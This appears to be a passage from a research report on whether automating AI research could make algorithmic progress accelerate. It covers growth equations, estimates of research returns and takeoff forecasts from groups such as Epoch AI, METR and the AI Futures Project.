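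Davidson's own forecast allows for this. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year. His replies are good reasons to distrust a number taken from factories, but much weaker support for any particular replacement.

### Assigning labor and compute at random

An experiment could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Random assignment would remove the confounding in the historical data, where the labs with the most chips also tend to have the best researchers and the most ambitious plans.

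Hiring and equipping many teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably reveal little about the elasticity, even if managers guessed well. With compute fixed and equal weights, doubling labor raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 47% at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58. Few managers could tell these gains apart. With 100 times the labor, output rises 2-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold at the same three elasticities. A useful experiment therefore needs very large differences in labor between teams, which are practical only with agents.

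A lab could test how well agent labor substitutes for experimental compute by varying the budget for each on a problem such as speeding up a training run. Agents would get $50, $500 or $5,000 for inference and, separately, one of the same three amounts for experiments. Ten attempts at each of the nine combinations would cost about $330,000. If agents with $5,000 for inference and $50 for experiments did nearly as well as those with $5,000 for both, labor would be a good substitute. TasteVal varied only the inference budget, and its result was inconclusive.

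The lab would have to keep each team of agents from seeing the other teams' results, since a team with little compute could otherwise copy what one with more compute had learned. It would also have to rerun the winning changes, as METR did in the speedrun, to remove those that won by luck. And because the agents would be today's models, the answer might not hold for later models that design experiments better.

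The lab would need to repeat the exercise with larger target models to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two equations. If the same experimental compute produced less progress as the target grew, the equation based on near-frontier experiments would be closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill propose a related test of whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. They point out that testing this at full scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could do it.

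## Growth models: when cheaper agents make progress accelerate

The elasticity of substitution describes how much research a lab gets from its agents and experiments at a given moment. Whether the pace of research keeps rising depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next one and how much harder that one is to find. Several groups have applied economists' standard equation for this to AI. Their estimates put AI research near the line between speeding up and slowing down, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

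### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is the general productivity of research.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5.

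The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is 1, then each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate. A fixed number of researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress. In Jones's theory, growth stays steady only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

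AI could change this because better algorithms supply more researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step. If agents do all the research, R equals the number of chips C times their efficiency A, which gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so self-sustaining acceleration requires r above 1.

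If no effort is duplicated, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, a lab that doubles cumulative research effort makes its algorithms four times as efficient. It can then run four times as many agents on the same chips, which is more than enough to make the next doubling come sooner.

This version of the model assumes that agents become more numerous but not smarter. Ord considers it a lower bound, because agents could also work on raising their own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether leaving out gains in intelligence makes the result too low or too high. Smarter researchers may be worth far more than extra ones, but intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

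### How quickly progress speeds up or slows down

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One agent writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two agents.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two agents need 3 months for the first doubling and four agents need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows. If the doublings take only 3 papers and then 4.5, they need 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of agents, which doubles each time. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the second to about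 1.7.

If research is fully automated and no effort is duplicated, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, roughly the pace Eth and Davidson suggest for when AI can first do all AI research. Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
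|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. Early progress is also weak evidence of which side of the threshold a lab is on. The first three doublings take 3.6 months at r = 0.8 and 2.9 months at r = 1.07, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

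Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency within a finite time whenever r is above 1. At r = 2, this happens after 3.4 months. Ord doubts anyone in the field expects this. The equation could still describe progress well over a large range of efficiency before some limit applies.

One such limit is the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the table takes 1.3 days. Doublings can't come that fast if a lab has to spend weeks training a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, progress can't head toward infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

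Eth and Davidson reply that a lab can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Some improvements, such as better agent software, need no new training run. But a lab that uses efficiency gains to save time has less left over for making the model more capable, so the time each generation takes still slows the loop, even if it doesn't stop it.

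Ord also points out that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite in finite time, although in the Jones equation the two occur together. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite on every date. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating would therefore not be evidence for the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion.

### Published estimates of r

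Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r. If efficiency and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, the Jones equation implies:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The growth rates are logarithmic, so r is 2 in a field where efficiency quadrupled while research effort doubled. The table shows the main estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that Tadepalli cites.

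| Estimate | What became more efficient | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
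| Ho and Whitfill, using OpenAI's staff and compute | Training language models | 0.96 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below 1. For training language models, the estimate depends heavily on how research effort is measured. It is 1.89 using the number of published papers, and about half that using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing.

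Ho and Whitfill consider both measures poor. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models owe much to work on image recognition. OpenAI's own inputs leave out academic research that the company draws on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r.

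Eth and Davidson's range rests more on judgment. They start from the image-recognition estimate and similar figures for other algorithms, and allow up to a doubling for methods that add to the gains from better training, such as improved agent software, and possibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They get one of their supporting figures, an r of 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% per year by a 7% yearly increase in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. They say to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

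All these estimates come from a period when labs were also getting more chips. Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill make a larger cut, of two-thirds, for fixed experimental compute. This lowers an r of 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of that estimate's range from 3.21 to 1.07, just above 1.

The equation may also be inaccurate at such speeds. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated research could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it allows a large enough team to make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

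### Tadepalli's two conditions

The Jones equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this assumption, he divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that agents can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of that work they do per unit of inference compute.

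Each kind of progress raises a different ceiling on total research effort:

research effort ≤ L + X

research effort ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of work agents can do (measured in researchers), and α is the share of tasks agents are able to do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in his main calculation.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and agents that can do the work of another 4,000. If the agents can do nine-tenths of research tasks, the first ceiling is only 5,000 researchers, while the second is about 370,000. The lab therefore needs cheaper agents, because teaching its current ones to do more tasks would only spread the same amount of agent labor over more tasks.

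If the agents can do the work of a million researchers but only on half of the tasks, the first ceiling is about a million and the second is 5,900. Making these agents cheaper would barely help, but raising their share of tasks from half to three-quarters would lift the second ceiling about sixfold, to 35,000.

Acceleration lasts only if both ceilings rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, both of which must be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the second ceiling doubles for each doubling of that effort.

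#### Efficiency returns

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points per year, or 2.5-fold, and research staff by 0.86, or 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are the ratio of the two log growth rates, 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. If they were 6% lower, they would fall below the threshold.

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates. The MIT team's estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, gets half the weight, and the other three share the rest equally.

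| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly growth, in log points | Efficiency returns if it were the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Three of the four estimates put efficiency returns above 1, and the fourth puts them near zero. Without the fourth, the average would give 1.26. The result of 1.07 is just above the threshold of 1 because of how Tadepalli weights sources that disagree, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference.

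How research effort is measured matters as much. Ho and Whitfill include experimental compute, which raises the estimated growth of research effort to about 1.15 log points per year and lowers estimated efficiency returns to 0.8. Tadepalli uses staff growth as his main figure because his model has no experiments, and takes the 1.15 figure as the high end of his range.

#### Capability returns

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes an agent can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Capability then depends on how much research work consists of tasks longer than the horizon.

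To find out, he looked at how long skilled people took on METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the lengths fit a pattern in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people do 40% of the work today, they will do 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two.

The formula for capability returns is:

capability returns = k × s × (growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × (growth of research staff))

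The exponent k, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, is 1.31. The software share s is 0.46, because much of the past growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which a lab with fixed chips can't repeat. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points per year. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

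The estimate of k is the weakest part. It comes from 15 tasks that take between 4 and 18.5 hours. METR chose those tasks to test AI, not to represent a researcher's year, which may include projects that take months. If very long projects are common, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work. Including tasks from the same data that take as little as one hour lowers k to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4. Capability returns would fall below 1 if k were below about 0.38.

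Capability returns are less sensitive to σ. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, they would still be about 1.35.

#### What the 49% means

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges he considered reasonable. Typical capability returns in these simulations were 2.01, lower than 3.45 because many of the alternative inputs are less favorable.

| Result | Share of simulations |
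|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that satisfy two inequalities, and it would change if Tadepalli chose different ranges or weights. It is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, and he says the data can't support a precise probability even if the model is right.

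His finding about which condition is harder to meet is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on where either figure falls relative to 1. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. The two conditions were never met together in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but they were in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

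The model leaves out experimental compute, so a lab could meet both conditions and still not have enough chips to run its experiments. If efficiency returns are 0.8 once experiments count as research effort, Ho and Whitfill's further reduction for fixed experimental compute would bring them below 0.3.

Other simplifications could make acceleration look less likely than it is. The model assumes people must always do some share of the tasks, however small. If agents did all the tasks, the second ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. The model also treats an agent with better research judgment than any human as only a more efficient worker, although its choice of direction might be worth more than any number of ordinary researchers.

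### Efficiency gains that need larger training runs

The outlier among Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), by the MIT team that also studied AI prices. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, the MIT team tried to reproduce it by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period.

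Few inventions made training even twice as efficient, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over a 2012-style model, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, even after adding estimates for inventions they hadn't tested.

Their explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. If the trend is extended to the computing power that notable AI models typically used, the transformer's advantage would be about 77-fold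 at 2017's level and, for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold at 2023's level.

So the measured gain from a single invention grew several-fold over six years in which the only change was that labs used more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that depend on scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The other changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years.

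This matters for acceleration because the feedback loop has to work with a fixed number of chips. A lab that stopped adding chips would keep the efficiency it has at its current scale, but it would no longer get the gains that come automatically with larger scale. Estimates of r that attribute those gains to research are therefore too high.

The size of the overestimate is uncertain. The 2.6-fold gain understates what research can do with fixed chips, because it leaves out the invention of the transformer. The extrapolation is also very long. The test models had at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 assume about a million times as much computing power as the point where the team's fitted trend begins. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the totals considerably. The data also stop before reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

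Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because labs kept building larger ones. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers and agents would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they have, as many academic groups already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### The 15% threshold

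Cunningham and colleagues avoid modeling research tasks and instead ask how much more research a lab gets done when its models improve. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × (proportional rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per log unit of efficiency) > 1

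They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold per year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Suppose a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency, and its next model scores about 4.5 points higher. If each point adds a little over 15% to research effort, those 4.5 points double the effort. The lab needs that increase to achieve the next efficiency doubling as quickly as the last. If each point adds less, every doubling takes longer than the one before.

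They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

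The 9% figure is probably too high for that period. Anthropic believes the fourfold gain is an overestimate. METR's survey found that AI made technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Research effort also includes experiments, so making people four times as productive increases it less than fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest also estimating the figure by multiplying agents' share of research spending by a measure of how well better models substitute for more copies of a model. That measure was 0.15 to 0.3 in older data. Even at the high end, agents would have to account for about half of a lab's research spending for the figure to reach 15%. In this report's company accounts, the rough estimate of agents' share at OpenAI was below a tenth of research compute.

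But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. In the extreme case where the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold also depends on r. If r were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, each point would need to add only about 8%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. If r were 0.5, the bottom of that range, each point would need to add about 31%.

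The estimate uses no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and no productivity survey newer than the one for Mythos Preview, so it leaves out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's Astra models. It is a fair estimate for the period up to spring 2026, but weak evidence about whether labs have crossed the threshold since then.

#### Temporary and narrow acceleration

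Even a lab that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which agents rapidly improve some parts of AI development until the other parts hold back progress. For example, if agents can improve only one of two equally expensive steps in training, they can at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

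Acceleration could also be narrow. Agents might become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while most of the economy changed little. This would still matter for takeoff, since these agents might discover a way for models to learn other skills faster.

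Cheaper inference creates a second feedback loop, because it lets a lab run more agents, which can look for further savings. This loop adds to the first, so together they could cross the threshold even if neither does alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak. In METR's speedrun experiment, agents' gains had nearly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, so running more of them would have added little.

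### Revenue and chips

The conditions so far assume a fixed number of chips, but a company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyzed such feedback loops in an April 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They treat algorithms, chips and other inputs as a network in which progress in one can speed up progress in the others.

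Cunningham and colleagues adapt their method to AI companies. They tabulate how much a 1% increase in each input, such as algorithmic efficiency or training compute, speeds up the growth of every other input. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the inputs reinforce one another overall, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

In the model, this depends on whether the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the first, better algorithms produce better models, which do more research. In the second, better models bring in money for training compute and data, which produce even better models. In the third, that money pays for experiments and agents, which improve the algorithms.

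In a rough calculation, the first loop has a strength of about 0.6 at 9% per index point. If we ignore data and the third loop, the second loop supplies the rest of what acceleration requires when each index point raises the company's spending on training compute by 6% to 7%. A response of that size is plausible, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. Including the third loop would lower the required response.

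This calculation is generous. It treats revenue as the result of better models, though some may come from other sources, such as customers gradually adopting older models. It also assumes that chip prices stay steady as spending rises, which is more realistic for one company than for all of them at once. In addition, labs pay for much of their computing with investors' money, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as sales.

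The loop looks much weaker so far in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

More chips would ease the two shortages most likely to prevent acceleration on fixed hardware. Labs could run more experiments, and larger training runs would again make scale-dependent algorithms more valuable. But this loop is slow because a large data center takes two years to build. If agents could double algorithmic efficiency in a month, a lab would go through up to 24 doublings in that time, so new chips could do little to help a software feedback loop that stalled within its first year.

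## Forecasts and simulations of the pace of takeoff

Several groups have combined estimates of research returns, chip supply and automation into simulations of takeoff, and others have asked experts how fast it would go. Most of these forecasts treat agents as cheap once they can do the work. They differ mainly on experiments, how good AI will get at choosing them, and when takeoff begins and ends.

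### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

Davidson's main quantity was the effective compute (chips times algorithmic efficiency) used in the largest training run. He guessed that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them, then simulated how quickly rising investment and AI's own help with research would close that gap. The median was 3 years, which means effective compute would grow about 22-fold per year. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years when the inputs are varied randomly.

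Davidson left the cost of agents out of his main measure of capability because he expected AI to cost less than a person at any task it could do. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he noted that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and did about 10^14 operations per second. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips could match a brain for $10 an hour, and he expected chips to keep getting cheaper. He allowed for two exceptions, since demand could push chip prices back up and AI might be very expensive when it first manages a task.

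The $10 figure has held up fairly well. At $120 an hour for human labor, Redwood Research's 3% cost ratio comes to $3.60 per hour of human work, and the less favorable 36% comes to about $43.

Davidson did account for the supply of chips. In his framework, AI has fully automated a task only if enough chips are available to replace everyone who does it. But this limit hardly matters with the default settings. According to a comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a forum post about the report, training an AI that can do everything takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computing power than running it for a working year. The computing power for one such training run could therefore supply roughly ten trillion years of work.

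Research in the framework also needs experimental compute, which grows with investment. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings originally put full automation in 2040, but chips and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. Updated inputs give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, has a benevolent planner choose how much to invest and how to divide computing power between training AI and running it. With its median settings, full automation arrives in 2034.

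### Years of progress in one year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated AI progress after AI can do all AI research, with the number of chips fixed. They measured progress in years at the recent pace, which includes gains from both chips and software. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that more than 3 years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than 10 years of progress would.

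The result depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, on the returns to research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The falling cost of agents is central because the simulation converts all gains into a number of parallel workers. An agent's starting cost matters less because it affects only the initial speed-up.

The AI Futures Project objects that it is unnatural to measure better research by a number of workers. It expects that if AI progress accelerates, the main cause will be better research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

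### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project built its own model around that idea and released it in December 2025. These are its main milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all the company's human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
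| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and a typical professional |

The model gives fixed percentages of a company's computing power to training, experiments and coding agents. It then combines coding labor with experimental compute:

experiments completed = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

C is experimental compute, L is coding labor from people and agents, and α is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 reflect diminishing returns to adding more of either. The central value of ρ is −0.155, which makes labor and compute slight complements.

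We can use this formula to compare the effects of expensive agents and scarce chips. Suppose agents do all the coding and the two inputs start with equal weights. If agents become ten times as expensive to run, the lab completes 45% fewer experiments. If it instead loses nine-tenths of its experimental compute, it completes 55% fewer. Once agents do 1,000 times as much coding, the same changes reduce the number of experiments by 36% and 63%, respectively. So as automation advances, the number of experiments depends less on the price of agents and more on the supply of chips.

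The fixed percentages are a weakness, since a real lab would reallocate its chips when agents improved. The developers considered using an optimal split but had trouble deciding what the split should optimize. For example, a lab that wanted the best possible model by the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments and then switch all of it to training.

Research effort in the model is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, so good taste makes up for scarce chips by making each experiment more valuable. AI's taste improves as its effective training compute grows, and in the model an agent with better taste costs no more to run. Improving taste, the main force behind a fast takeoff, is therefore almost independent of what agents cost.

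It is also very uncertain. If taste keeps rising at the same rate, an agent nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable. No human researcher is close to that level, so nobody can check the figure.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, published results for his own settings. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make progress keep accelerating. In the median case they weren't, and each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the last. The simulated chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because a lab with abundant labor could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

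The project's estimate of 1.5 years for a takeoff at full speed covers a shorter span, from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes one possible version of such a takeoff, in which a lab's compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, and better AI makes research another ten times as fast by the end. Research would then be about 28 times as fast after 18 months as at the start. The scenario takes the 1.5 years as given and doesn't divide research compute between agents and experiments.

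#### Earlier versions and revisions

The project's earlier forecast, published with its *AI 2027* scenario, assumed much more about agents. The *Takeoff Forecast* defined its milestones partly by low cost, so a superhuman coder had to be cheap enough for a company to run many copies. The *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

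The December 2025 model put full coding automation up to five years later than that forecast. About two years of the delay came from estimating a smaller effect of early automation on research. New parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute each added about a year. A change in the cost of running agents was not among the reasons.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and the speed-up programmers get from AI as ways to estimate that date. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting model so that a lab has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

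### The update of November 10, 2026

The largest revision followed a METR investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

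Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8) gives the same figure, and the same adjustment changes METR's range to about 1.2 to 2.4. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

This measured speed-up moved the forecast more than any other input. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

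They checked the date in several ways:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
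| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several use the same reports from Anthropic's staff or METR's estimate for the company. The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the model usually produces.

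#### Agents or more experiments?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also took METR's findings as a sign of very fast progress. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier rate and a plausible case that the cause is automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

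Karthik Tadepalli initially largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind, and he now disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

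If labor and compute grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the combined gain. AI would then be responsible for about 44% of the acceleration (55% of METR's 80%), consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out a large effect from experimental compute.

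AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra chips, since Anthropic bought them because AI had made research more productive. For a forecast, though, it matters more whether the speed-up came from better agents or from more chips, because a lab can copy better agents at once but can keep adding experiments only as fast as it can get chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, separately objects that METR's report is about automating AI research, so it provides little information about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which agents can't get just by writing better code.

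The November update is good evidence that AI research is speeding up faster than the project's model predicted. It is weaker evidence for a date in 2027, because it depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and a speed-up as low as 1.2 is within METR's range.

### If growth in computing power slows

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) reached a very different result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double.

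When they applied this to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability arrived seven years later than it would if the existing trend continued. The delay comes from the assumption that algorithms can't keep improving without more compute, not from the price of agents. That assumption also rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start.

Recent data fit this theory poorly. Growth in the computing power of new AI chips has slowed since 2023, but METR's latest time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, faster than before. The theory could still be right if growth in the leading labs' own compute sped up while growth in the world's supply slowed, or if the newer, harder tasks aren't comparable with the old ones.

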